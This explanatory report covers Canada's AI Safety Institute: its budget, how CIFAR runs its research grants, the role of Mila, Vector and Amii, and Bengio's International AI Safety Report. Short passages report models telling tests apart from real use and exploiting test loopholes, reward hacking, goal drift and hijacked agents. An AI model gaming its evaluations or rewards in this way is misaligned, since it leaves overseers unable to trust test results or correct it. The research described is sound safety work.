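# The Canadian AI Safety Institute and its ties to Mila, the Vector Institute, Amii and Yoshua Bengio

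## What the Canadian AI Safety Institute is and how it reaches outside researchers

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) is a federal office that studies the risks of advanced AI systems through government projects and by funding research at universities and institutes. The federal government launched it in Montréal on 12 November 2024 and, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), gave it an initial budget of $50 million over five years. Dollar figures here are Canadian unless marked otherwise. "CAISI" here means the Canadian institute, not the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has the same initials.

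The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI) is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that handles industrial and research policy. CAISI says it aims to enable governments to understand the risks of advanced AI and act on them. The risks it includes range from fraud and impersonation using AI-generated content to systems that are inherently dangerous or hinder human oversight.

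CAISI has no regulatory authority, and its role is to fund research and inform policy options (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). This limit mattered less in the original plan, because in November 2024 the government presented the institute as part of a package that included a proposed statute, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill died two months later when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, but CAISI continued.

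### Two research streams

A dedicated office at ISED looks after policy coordination and international work. For research, CAISI relies mostly on two other organisations.

Investigator-led research, in which scientists propose the questions, goes through CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), a research charity based in Toronto. The government is paying CIFAR $27 million under a contribution agreement, which in Canadian federal practice sets conditions on how the recipient spends the money and accounts for it. CIFAR then makes grants to researchers. In *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*, Brooks (2024) wrote that CIFAR steers the resulting scheme, the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR, in close collaboration with research institutions across the country.

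Government-directed research goes through the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the federal government's laboratory organisation, under a memorandum of understanding. These projects serve government priorities such as cybersecurity, or involve safety institutes in other countries. CAISI had begun 13 of them, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), which briefs the minister for questions in the House of Commons. The note is dated 15 September 2025 but describes grants from that November, so the count is probably from the end of the year. The topics include deepfake detection, safe robotic automation, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for testing models. CAISI has also joined multilingual model tests led by Singapore and the UK, contributing in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu.

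The announcements imply that CIFAR's $27 million comes out of CAISI's original $50 million budget. If so, a little over half of that budget went to a body outside government, which would leave about $23 million for the NRC projects and the ISED office combined. The government has not published a breakdown of the remainder.

None of these sums is large by industry standards. Lowey compared the $27 million with Amazon's capital spending, which the company's chief executive expected to average about US$25 billion a quarter in 2025. Catherine Régis, who co-directs the CIFAR programme, called the gap a challenge without easy solutions, but argued that countries still need independent public research or the gap will keep growing.

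### Mila, Vector and Amii

CIFAR could build on an existing research network. Since 2017 the federal government has paid for the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy. CIFAR coordinates the strategy and three national AI institutes deliver it (Rutka, 2024, *Federal government announces support for AI priorities*). According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, the aim was to attract, keep and develop academic researchers and to build centres of expertise in Montréal, Toronto and Edmonton.

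Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, an institute in Montréal. Its researchers work on basic machine learning methods and on applications, such as an open-source fact-checking assistant that one group built for journalists.

The Vector Institute in Toronto has a similar mix. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada highlights its work on Aardvark Weather, an open-source forecasting model that needs a thousandth of the usual computing power. Other Vector researchers apply machine learning to cancer detection and surgery.

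Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute in Edmonton, is strongest in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and reward. Its AI courses reach about 125,000 students a year. *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026) describes a five-person safety team assembled after CAISI's launch: a programme lead, two applied research scientists, a machine learning engineer and a postdoctoral fellow.

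The institutes' federal funding is separate from CAISI's. According to the Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions*, Vector has its own contribution agreement under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy from 2020–21 to 2026–27, which officials amended in March 2025 to add money and a final year. The Government of Canada lists the same dates and amendment for Amii. So CAISI is a newer federal funder of the institutes, and they could continue without its grants.

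Individual scientists can also be tied to CIFAR by holding a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a federally funded research position that CIFAR administers with the three institutes. A Chair holder typically keeps a university professorship and is affiliated with one of the institutes, though not always one in the same province. Mi Jung Park, for example, holds a Chair through Amii in Alberta and works at the University of British Columbia. The programme has funded more than 150 researchers in total and had 130 Chairs as of the Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

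Bengio, a Turing Award winner and professor at the Université de Montréal, was Mila's scientific director and a Canada CIFAR AI Chair when CAISI began. He leads the International AI Safety Report, which CIFAR used as the first roadmap for its CAISI programme. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design.

### Who chooses the projects

CIFAR runs the programme with help from a Research Council, whose formal role is to advise it. Council members meet monthly over Zoom and receive a small annual honorarium. CIFAR filled three of the Council's seats through an open call. Two co-directors, whom CIFAR appointed on 12 December 2024, lead it. Régis is a law professor at the Université de Montréal and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Mila. Nicolas Papernot works on computer security and privacy at the University of Toronto and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair at Vector.

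The full list appeared in February 2025, in Brooks (2025), in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*:

| Affiliation | Members |
|---|---|
| Mila | Catherine Régis (co-director), Benjamin Prud'homme, Reihaneh Rabbany |
| Vector Institute | Nicolas Papernot (co-director), Sheila McIlraith, Deval Pandya |
| Amii | Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac, Geoffrey Rockwell |
| CIFAR | Elissa Strome |
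| NRC | Joel Martin |
| University of British Columbia | Mathias Lécuyer |

Eight of the eleven came from the three institutes, and five of those eight held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Nobody on the list came from ISED, the department that funds the programme.

Besides advising, Council members join external experts in evaluating proposals for CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a small-grant call for projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars. They assess proposals on five criteria: potential societal impact (35%), originality and significance (25%), the applicants' research record (15%), feasibility (15%) and the mix of disciplines on the team (10%). Applicants must explain how their project addresses CAISI's priority research areas, which include synthetic content, AI alignment and risk governance. Winners later present their findings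 to the Council.

The government therefore has a say in the topics, while scientists judge the proposals. CIFAR probably means this when it calls the programme independent, as it does in *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026). Independence from ministers in the choice of projects has some value, particularly if a project produces results that a government keen on AI adoption would not welcome. But the word shouldn't suggest independence from the institutes, whose people both judge proposals and receive grants.

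The programme's larger grants fund Solution Networks, which are teams that work together for several years. CIFAR's 2026 call for these networks required every team to include at least one person with a faculty or staff affiliation at Amii, Mila or Vector, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026). The call for small grants required only a faculty post at a Canadian university.

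An applicant may work at a co-director's own institute, which creates a conflict of interest. CIFAR does not appear to have published a rule for handling this. Its 2025 call covers eligibility, evaluation criteria and reporting duties, but not conflicts. CIFAR holds its reviewers to a "Statement of Principles & Code of Conduct", mentioned in its *Use of Generative AI in the Review of Applications*. Such a code would normally cover conflicts, but neither its text nor any recusal rule for the Research Council seems to be public, though CIFAR may well apply such a rule privately.

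Canada's federal granting agencies publish their conflict-of-interest policy. The Government of Canada's *Conflict of Interest and Confidentiality* bars a committee member with a conflict of interest from taking part in reviewing the application concerned. Nothing shows that this policy binds CIFAR. If CIFAR applied a similar rule and treated a shared institute as a conflict, eight of the council's eleven original members could still review a proposal from Mila alone. Only Strome, Martin and Lécuyer could review one from a team drawn from all three institutes, so the external experts would have to do most of the reviewing.

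Some overlap would be hard to avoid, because Canada has few AI safety researchers and many of them work at these institutes. That seems like a reason to have a rule and publish it.

### The 2026 strategy and its critics

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a new national AI strategy, "AI for All". It includes $50 million to expand CAISI, equal to the institute's initial budget. Mila, the Vector Institute and Amii get $130 million for commercialisation programmes, including support for founders-in-residence, who build startups out of research. The number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs is to rise from 130 to nearly 200.

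Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, welcomed the package and stressed keeping talent in Canada and giving it the resources to do research, in an interview with McLauchlan (2026) for *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*. But the institutes' commercialisation funding is more than two and a half times CAISI's new funding, and the Government of Canada wants them to turn more of their breakthroughs into Canadian companies. Safety research is one of several things the government is asking of the institutes, and probably not the main one.

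The government has not said publicly how CAISI's new $50 million will be divided among CIFAR, the NRC and ISED's own office. It says the money is for tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research, and conducting transparent evaluations of AI models. The Prime Minister mentioned only the evaluations when announcing the expansion. Model testing has so far belonged mainly to the government-directed stream, so CIFAR's share could be smaller than it was the first time, but this is a guess based on the wording.

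On 13 October 2026, Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on AI security and recommitted CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute to cooperation, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two governments plan regular exchanges on frontier AI capabilities and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

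Some critics doubt that more money for CAISI addresses the right problem. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, complained on the day of the strategy's release that the government had spent freely and put off the hard decisions about law. In *AI for All, Details to Follow*, Geist accepts the decision to drop an EU-style AI act but objects that nothing specific to AI will take its place. He writes that the risks from automated hiring decisions and police use of AI "can't be solved solely through more funding for the AI Safety Institute". He would start with a transparency law requiring companies to disclose where they use AI and which works they trained it on.

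Canadian businesses have been slow to adopt AI, and government ministers argue that people won't use what they don't trust. To increase adoption, they propose to build trust through stronger privacy law, an online safety regime that covers chatbots as well as social media, a certification scheme for trustworthy products, and the additional CAISI evaluations. According to Geist, AI minister Evan Solomon thinks the previous government "over-indexed" on regulation.

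The government and Geist disagree about whether AI needs legal duties of its own, but their positions are closer than they sound. The government isn't offering CAISI as a substitute for all law, and Geist doesn't say that CAISI is useless. Geist seems to be right about his own examples. CAISI could show that a hiring tool treats some applicants unfairly, but making an employer stop using it would take another law and another body. CAISI also depends on developers for access to their models. Its arrangement with Cohere, the Toronto company that builds large language models for businesses and governments, is a memorandum of understanding, and none of the actions listed in the strategy would require a company to open a model for testing.

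## Research grants to scientists at Mila, Vector and Amii

Between June 2025 and March 2026, the CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announced 24 research projects in four rounds, worth about $4.4 million in total. Eighteen include at least one researcher from Mila, the Vector Institute or Amii. The table uses the affiliations listed in CIFAR's announcements, so it may miss people with looser ties to an institute.

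| Round | Projects | Mila | Vector | Amii | None of the three | Announced money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst projects, June 2025 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | $1 million |
| Solution Networks, November 2025 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $1.4 million |
| Alignment Project, February 2026 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | $1 million |
| Catalyst projects, March 2026 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | just over $1 million |
| Total | 24 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | about $4.4 million |

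One of the June 2025 projects has researchers from both Mila and Amii, so it appears in both columns. The institutes have nearly equal totals, but Mila took part in half of the first ten projects and in only one since. Vector is the only institute with members in the two Solution Networks, which are by far the largest grants.

### The first ten projects

CIFAR's list of past Catalyst grants goes back to at least 2020, before CAISI existed. All six of the 2024 grants were for general machine learning topics and went to teams that included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair. For CAISI, CIFAR kept the format and narrowed the subject to safety. Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that each project received $100,000 for one year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers. All ten teams again included a Chair. CIFAR may have restricted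 the round to Chairs or turned to the people it knew best. Either way, the programme's first grants went to scientists the federal government was already funding.

The funded projects vary widely. Alán Aspuru-Guzik at Vector is designing safety systems for chemistry laboratories that run themselves, including a recorder like an aircraft's black box. Mi Jung Park at Amii wants to stop diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, from memorising private information in their training data. Foutse Khomh at Mila is working with Lei Ma and Randy Goebel at Amii on safety tests for AI in robots, coding tools and self-driving cars. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and two Mila researchers are trying to detect false information planted in knowledge graphs, the structured collections of facts behind some search tools and chatbots. Gauthier Gidel at Mila is automating the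 search for weaknesses in language models so that developers can fix them. Bengio has a project on explaining what such models produce.

Sheila McIlraith of Vector won a grant to turn material such as a training manual into formal rules for AI agents that people can read and check. She had joined the programme's Research Council four months earlier. Brooks does not say who judged the round, and McIlraith may well have taken no part.

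### One project from each institute

Matthew Taylor, a Chair at Amii, and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building CIPHER, a tool for detecting foreign interference in domestic politics. It combines a model that handles several kinds of media with the judgment of experts. Once they have trained the model, they plan to deploy it through a global network of civil society organisations. Davidson said in January 2026 that the system was still in development.

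The human experts matter because the text of a message often doesn't reveal who is behind it. A foreign agency and a sincere citizen can post the same false claim about an election. Coordination, such as many accounts pushing one story at once, is a better clue, and someone who knows the country can often tell whether it is normal. But experts are slow, so CIPHER's value will depend on how much it can sort before a person has to look. It will also depend on how often it flags genuine political speech, because the organisations using it will act on those flags.

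Gillian Hadfield, a Chair at Vector, works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. A common method is to collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to give answers they would rate highly. Hadfield starts from the fact that people's values conflict and that societies have developed institutions to reconcile competing interests. An AI agent that could reason about a community's norms might fit in without anyone having to write down all the community's values in advance.

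Hadfield is studying this with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn at once and each one's results depend on what the others do. The project uses a debate framework to assess and improve the agents' reasoning about norms. In AI safety research, debate usually means that two systems argue opposite sides before a judge, on the theory that a bad argument is easier to spot when an opponent attacks it. Critics often object that judges may reward persuasiveness over truth. This seems harder to fix for norms than for facts, since there is often no agreed answer to check the winner against. Good reasoning about norms would also solve only part of the alignment problem, because an agent that correctly predicts what a community would condemn might do it anyway.

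Jackie Chi Kit Cheung, a Chair at Mila, and Jin Guo, both of McGill University, study how programmers can keep control of code that AI tools write, edit and debug. They plan to gather programmers' experiences, design interfaces with them, and test the results. They aim to build a safety framework that gives engineers more insight into what the tools are doing.

However, if an interface gives programmers more control by asking them to approve every step, they lose much of the time the tool saved and may start approving changes without reading them. A good test would therefore measure whether programmers catch more errors, as well as whether they feel in control. One year is a short time for this work, particularly when coding tools change every few months.

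### Fake evidence and Nigerian Pidgin

CIFAR intends Solution Networks to produce something people can use. The call for proposals excludes projects that mainly advance a field of study or are purely technical, according to Memorial University's summary. The two networks launched in November 2025 each receive $700,000 over two years (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*).

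Bagheri co-directs the network on courts with Maura Grossman, who is affiliated with Vector, the University of Waterloo and Osgoode Hall Law School. The team is concerned with fake images and videos submitted as evidence, and court documents containing material made up by a language model. Bagheri points out that forging evidence used to take time and money but is now quick and cheap. Courts can't always afford an expert to examine it. The team plans a free, open-source tool for everyone from clerks and judicial officers to people representing themselves, as Canadian Lawyer reported in *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework*. CIFAR's *Safeguarding Courts from Synthetic AI Content* describes the goal as supporting human judgment, not replacing it.

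Grossman argues that even a tool that got 50 to 70 percent of the way to ruling out synthetic content would help courts a great deal. Whether it would depends on how often it wrongly flags genuine videos. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 videos are fake, and a tool catches 70 percent of the fakes but also flags 10 percent of the real ones. It would flag 35 fakes and 95 genuine videos, so most of its warnings would be wrong. Grossman also wants the tool to indicate when its result is uncertain, which should help if judges take notice.

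CIFAR's current list of members also includes Mathias Lécuyer of the University of British Columbia, who was not in the November announcement. Like McIlraith, he was on the original Research Council.

The other network works on Nigerian Pidgin English, which over 140 million people speak. Its co-directors are Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Vector, and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify Pidgin as toxic or offensive, which can lead to censorship on social media or worse treatment by automated services. The team includes three researchers at Nigerian universities, and a group of citizens in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and the models. The team plans to publish the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin, along with an open-source toolkit for auditing models and reducing bias. The International Development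 Research Centre (IDRC), a federal body that funds research in developing countries, is paying part of the cost.

### The Alignment Project

In July 2025 CAISI agreed to contribute $1 million through CIFAR to the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. The fund had $29 million (£15.9 million) at launch, according to the Government of Canada (2025), so Canada's share was about 3 percent. Other backers include Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder. The fund offers research grants of up to $1.8 million, more computing power than academics can usually get, and venture capital from private investors for commercial work on alignment. Bengio is on its advisory board.

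CAISI's contribution seems to have gone to researchers in Canada rather than into a common pool. In February 2026, CIFAR announced four Canadian projects, each with $165,000 for one year and a possible second year, as Brooks (2026) reported in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*. That is less than a tenth of the fund's maximum grant, but the projects also get computing resources and expert support. LawZero also has an Alignment Project grant, separate from these four.

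Bei Jiang, a Chair at Amii, is working on failures so rare that ordinary testing misses them. If a model fails once in a million uses, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no failure. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Jiang wants to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events, which might give useful estimates from far less testing.

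Linglong Kong, also a Chair at Amii, studies models that drift from their intended goals after deployment. Kong will test whether developers can correct this drift by training a model further, with little data, while it is in use. One behaviour that might need correcting is reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts to score well (Amii, 2026). A finding that corrective training isn't reliable enough, and that developers need more fundamental safeguards, would be at least as useful.

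Zhijing Jin, a Chair at Vector, is using game theory to look for provable limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together. Such proofs hold only if their assumptions about the agents' options and incentives are right, which may be hard to ensure for real systems. Yonatan Kahn, a University of Toronto professor, will train models on simulated physics data. Because the researchers generate the data, they know the quantities behind it and can check whether a model has learned them. CIFAR lists Kahn only under the university, but Amii describes both Toronto grantees as Chairs at Vector. If Amii is right, 19 of the 24 projects include a researcher from one of the three institutes.

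### Projects led from the social sciences

Only three of the eight Catalyst projects of March 2026 list anyone from the institutes: Jean-François Godbout's project at Mila, one that Jin shares with Matt Ratto of the University of Toronto, and one with Kevin Leyton-Brown of Amii. Most of the change is due to the terms of the call, which required lead researchers to come from the social sciences or humanities and did not require anyone on the team to have an institute affiliation. The institutes mainly employ computer scientists, who could still join as collaborators. CIFAR encouraged applicants to work with technical researchers and offered to help find partners.

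CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight. Each could receive up to $70,000 a year for two years, so all eight could receive at most $1.12 million. The announced total was just over $1 million, so most teams probably got close to the maximum. Each team could spend no more than a fifth of its grant on computing.

Several teams are studying how chatbots change people's minds. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto will survey a nationally representative sample of voters several times to compare people who talk to a chatbot repeatedly with people who do so once. They will also vary whether the chatbot uses earlier conversations to personalise its arguments, which should separate the effect of familiarity from that of personalisation, according to Davidson (2026) in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*. Godbout's team will run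 experiments in English and French on whether AI can correct false beliefs. Seth Wynes and Sam Johnson at the University of Waterloo will test AI safeguards that detect biased information during public consultations.

Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto is studying when a medical chatbot's show of empathy leads people to trust it too much. Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia and partners, including members of First Nations organisations, are designing a way for Indigenous communities to govern AI themselves. Leyton-Brown and two researchers in economics or computer science at the University of British Columbia want standards for certifying AI for particular professional roles, such as those in healthcare and finance.

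Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager at Waterloo, with Rohit Lamba of Cornell University, are looking for ways to let communities steer a model's behaviour. They will use quadratic voting, among other techniques. In quadratic voting, casting *n* votes on an issue takes *n*² credits. Someone who cares strongly can cast more votes, but each extra vote takes more credits than the last, which makes it harder for a determined few to dominate. A known weakness is that groups can coordinate, or one person can use several accounts, to get votes for fewer credits. The team is also working on resistance to strategic manipulation, which will matter a lot if the method is to be used on a public AI system.

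### How much of the $27 million this is

CIFAR awarded $2.4 million in 2025, committed $1 million to the Alignment Project and added just over $1 million in March 2026. That comes to about 16 percent of the $27 million in its agreement with the government, leaving about $22.6 million.

These figures are commitments rather than spending, because the networks and many of the March 2026 projects run for two years. The 2025 figure also seems to include IDRC's contribution to the Pidgin network, because ten grants of $100,000 and two of $700,000 add up to $2.4 million. The Alignment Project figure is also approximate. Its four grants cost $660,000 for the first year, and extending them all at the same rate would bring the total to $1.32 million.

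The sum excludes CIFAR's costs of running the programme, including the Council's honoraria, the annual research meeting and any support for the institutes outside the grant rounds. CIFAR has not published those amounts with its awards. If the agreement runs for five years from November 2024, as CAISI's original budget does, CIFAR would need to announce about $6 million a year from March 2026 to spend the whole remainder on grants, compared with a little over $3 million a year up to then.

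No later round seems to have followed by July 2026, when the March projects were still the most recent safety awards on CIFAR's *The Pan-Canadian AI Strategy* page. Memorial's listing of the Solution Network call gives a deadline of 21 April 2026, but its two topics match the networks that CIFAR had already launched, so it may be the original call with a new date.

### Safety work at the institutes

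Each institute also does safety work of its own that it or CIFAR presents as part of the programme's record. Mila's AI Safety Studio works on the risks of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, and is developing safeguards for vulnerable users. Vector tested 11 leading AI models for reliability and accuracy, with high-stakes uses in mind, though Davidson gives no scores and doesn't describe the tests. CIFAR's *Building safer AI with advanced evaluation methods* (2025) reports that two Vector Chairs, Wenhu Chen and Victor Zhong, are also developing evaluation methods, and argues that even a small failure in a model can affect millions of people.

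Amii's Trust and Safety team spent 2025 hiring and setting its research agenda, which covers vulnerabilities in the most advanced models and how to design and test new safeguards. Lefaivre Škopac wrote in January 2026 that the team was moving from preparation to research projects.

It is unclear whether CAISI paid for any of this. Davidson includes the Studio and the Vector study among projects "awarded in 2025", which suggests that it did. But the ten Catalyst projects and two networks account for all 12 projects and all $2.4 million that CIFAR reported for that year. CIFAR may have funded the institutes separately, or it may have publicised work that the institutes paid for from other sources, such as their own federal agreements. Amii calls itself a "key partner" of the programme, which fits both explanations. Separate funding would account for some of the $22.6 million.

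### Research as soft power

The programme began making grants as governments were turning from AI safety to AI adoption. Régis, its co-director, said in June 2025 that the shift worried her, but that Canada could use its strength in research as soft power. The Canadian Press reported her remarks in an article iNFOnews published as *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*.

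Some evidence supports this. CAISI and Australia jointly lead research on synthetic content within the international network of AI safety institutes, and published a research agenda for it in July 2025, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. Canada also joined the Alignment Project, a much larger fund, by contributing $1 million. But soft power depends on people elsewhere using the results, and most of the projects are too new to judge. The Pidgin benchmarks could be an early test, since they will reduce the bias only if the companies that build language models run them and act on the results.

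## The International AI Safety Report and Bengio's advice to Ottawa

CIFAR's first guide to CAISI's research priorities was the International AI Safety Report, a recurring review of the evidence on what advanced AI systems can do, what harm they might cause, and how to prevent it. Bengio chairs the report, but it comes from outside CAISI and the Canadian government. It began in the UK a year before CAISI existed, and British officials still do much of the work of running it.

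### How the report works

In November 2023 the UK hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there wanted a shared account of the science, and the UK commissioned Bengio to deliver one. The UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, supplied the secretariat. According to the UK government (2025), it will continue to do so until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home.

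The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out rules for the first cycle that give the chair, Bengio, a lot of power. He picks the writers and senior advisers and has the final say on scope and wording. Each country that attended the summit nominates someone to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel can't agree, Bengio decides, and members who still object can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules bar the report from recommending policies.

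Governments can therefore comment and dissent, but they can't veto a sentence. By contrast, member governments of the UN's climate panel approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster and probably allows blunter conclusions, but governments can more easily ignore a report whose wording they never approved.

Mila has a substantial part in the report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists nine secretariat staff from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila. One of the five, Benjamin Prud'homme, was also on the original Research Council for CIFAR's CAISI programme. Shalaleh Rismani of Mila was one of the four core writers, and Sören Mindermann, also of Mila, advised Bengio on the science.

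The same edition lists nobody from CAISI or ISED among its writers, advisers or secretariat. Canada's panel member in July 2025 was Mona Nemer, the federal Chief Science Advisor, according to the member list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. So the federal government has a formal role in the report, but it doesn't seem to exercise that role through CAISI.

### The editions so far

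An interim edition with 75 contributors came out in May 2024. The contributors disagreed about how quickly AI would improve.

The first full edition followed on 29 January 2025, with 96 contributors. It warned that AI agents, which carry out tasks without a user watching, could do things they shouldn't or be hijacked, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks*. It also found that developers didn't really know why their models behaved as they did, and that nobody had good ways to measure or monitor the risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that its experts still disagreed on both major and minor questions.

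A yearly report goes out of date quickly in this field, so Bengio's team added two short updates. The first, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out in October and covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk. The second came out in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The current edition dates from February 2026 and had more than 100 contributors. Three of its findings matter most here:

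- AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. This describes the systems of 2025 and is no guide to those of late 2026.
- Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.
- Testing models before release had become less reliable, because it was more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests.

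The finding about tests complicates CAISI's planned expansion, which includes model evaluations. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, a good result is little evidence of how it will behave in actual use. CAISI would need to work on better tests as well as run existing ones.

### Who backs it, and a criticism

According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's panel. The UK, China and the EU were among the report's backers. Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back it, although a lawyer from the US Commerce Department was still on the panel list in July 2025. But American companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed the draft.

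Governments that back the report commit to very little. The panel gives only technical feedback, and the 2026 edition includes a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

Some researchers doubted early on that a report led by one country would be enough. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) examined the limits of the UK-led report and of the UN's efforts. They proposed splitting the work between a UN-led process covering AI broadly and an independent report focused on the risks of advanced AI. A process that includes every country has more legitimacy, but it is likely to be slower and more political.

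Bengio and colleagues came closest to replying when they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered, and said the narrower scope would complement broader efforts such as the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Pouget and colleagues had wanted a similar division of labour.

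However, Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel. Mila reports that the panel's preliminary findings, like the International AI Safety Report, make no policy recommendations, and that they leave out military uses of AI. Having the same person lead the panel and the report should reduce duplication, but it also makes them less useful as checks on each other.

Bengio also campaigns for regulation, which raises a related worry that his views could influence the report too much, given how much control the chair has. The contributors offer some protection because they include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, who are well known for arguing that AI will change society more gradually than people like Bengio fear.

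### Did the report guide CAISI's research?

When CAISI launched, Brooks wrote that the report would be the "initial roadmap" for choosing the CIFAR programme's priority areas. Only the interim edition existed then. CIFAR opened its first call for grants on 30 January 2025, the day after the first full edition came out, so it is very unlikely to have based the call on that edition. Nicolas Papernot, who co-directs the programme, told Hemmadi that it would try to answer some of the questions in the report.

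The table compares the risks in the 2026 edition with priorities CIFAR has named and with the grants announced up to March 2026. CIFAR's announcements do not always list every priority, and some projects would fit more than one row.

| Risk in the 2026 edition | Priority named by CIFAR | Funded work |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Synthetic content | Fake evidence in courts |
| Influence and manipulation | AI-generated disinformation | Foreign interference, persuasion by chatbots |
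| Cyberattacks | Left to the NRC | None apparent |
| Biological and chemical risks | Not named | Nearest: safety in automated chemistry labs |
| Unreliable systems | Safe use in fields such as health care | Tests for robots and coding tools, rare failures |
| Loss of control | AI alignment | Agents' reasoning about norms, models that drift from their goals |
| Effects on jobs | Not named | None apparent |
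| Human autonomy | Not named | Excessive trust in medical chatbots |

The programme matches the report well on synthetic content, manipulation, reliability and alignment. But this is weak evidence of influence, because the report covers so many common worries about advanced AI that a programme whose leaders had never read it would probably match on several rows too.

Biological weapons are prominent in the 2026 edition, yet no CIFAR grant seems to address them directly. CIFAR may have thought that such work belongs in government laboratories, or Canadian academics may not have proposed any. CIFAR has also funded work on bias in how language models treat Nigerian Pidgin and on privacy in image generators. The 2025 edition covered bias and privacy, but the 2026 edition excludes them from its scope. CIFAR made both awards before that change.

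In January 2025 the programme planned to fund networks on problems such as how developers, users and regulators could share information about vulnerabilities in AI systems. That idea seems to have disappeared, since neither of the two networks launched so far works on it. This looks like a missed opportunity, because by autumn 2026 governments and scientists were calling for shared reporting of AI incidents.

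Hemmadi (2024) reported in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute* that, in addition to the grants, CIFAR's $27 million would subsidise Mila, Vector and Amii to hire staff scientists for safety work. That may explain why some of the institutes' projects, such as those of Amii's safety team, don't appear in the grant rounds. If so, the programme may cover more of the report's risks than the table shows.

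Elissa Strome, who directs the national AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi in 2024 that researchers needed to work urgently on issues such as bias and disinformation, but that CAISI "can't ignore" existential risks. The grants broadly fit that order of priorities. The comparison is loose, but CIFAR seems to have treated the report as a list of topics to choose from, with most of the choices depending on Canadian researchers' interests.

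### What Bengio has advised

Bengio was already advising the federal government when CAISI began. At the launch he said that getting the benefits of AI would require steering it wisely, and that the institute would help Canadian researchers do so.

The government also set up a Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group in 2025, apparently with Bengio as chair, to advise it on AI risks. It is unclear whether the group is still active. Bengio testified as an individual before a Senate committee on 12 March 2026, and neither the committee chair's introduction nor Bengio's summary of his policy posts mentioned the group.

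His recommendations that day, in the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology's *Evidence* (2026), went well beyond anything the International AI Safety Report could propose:

- **Regulation.** Canada should draw on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Bengio helped to write, and on SB 53, a California law. Companies would have to document how they assess and manage risks, and a regulator could stop them if a system was too dangerous.
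- **Testing before release.** A company that can't give strong scientific assurances that its system is safe shouldn't be allowed to deploy it. The bar should be higher for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards.
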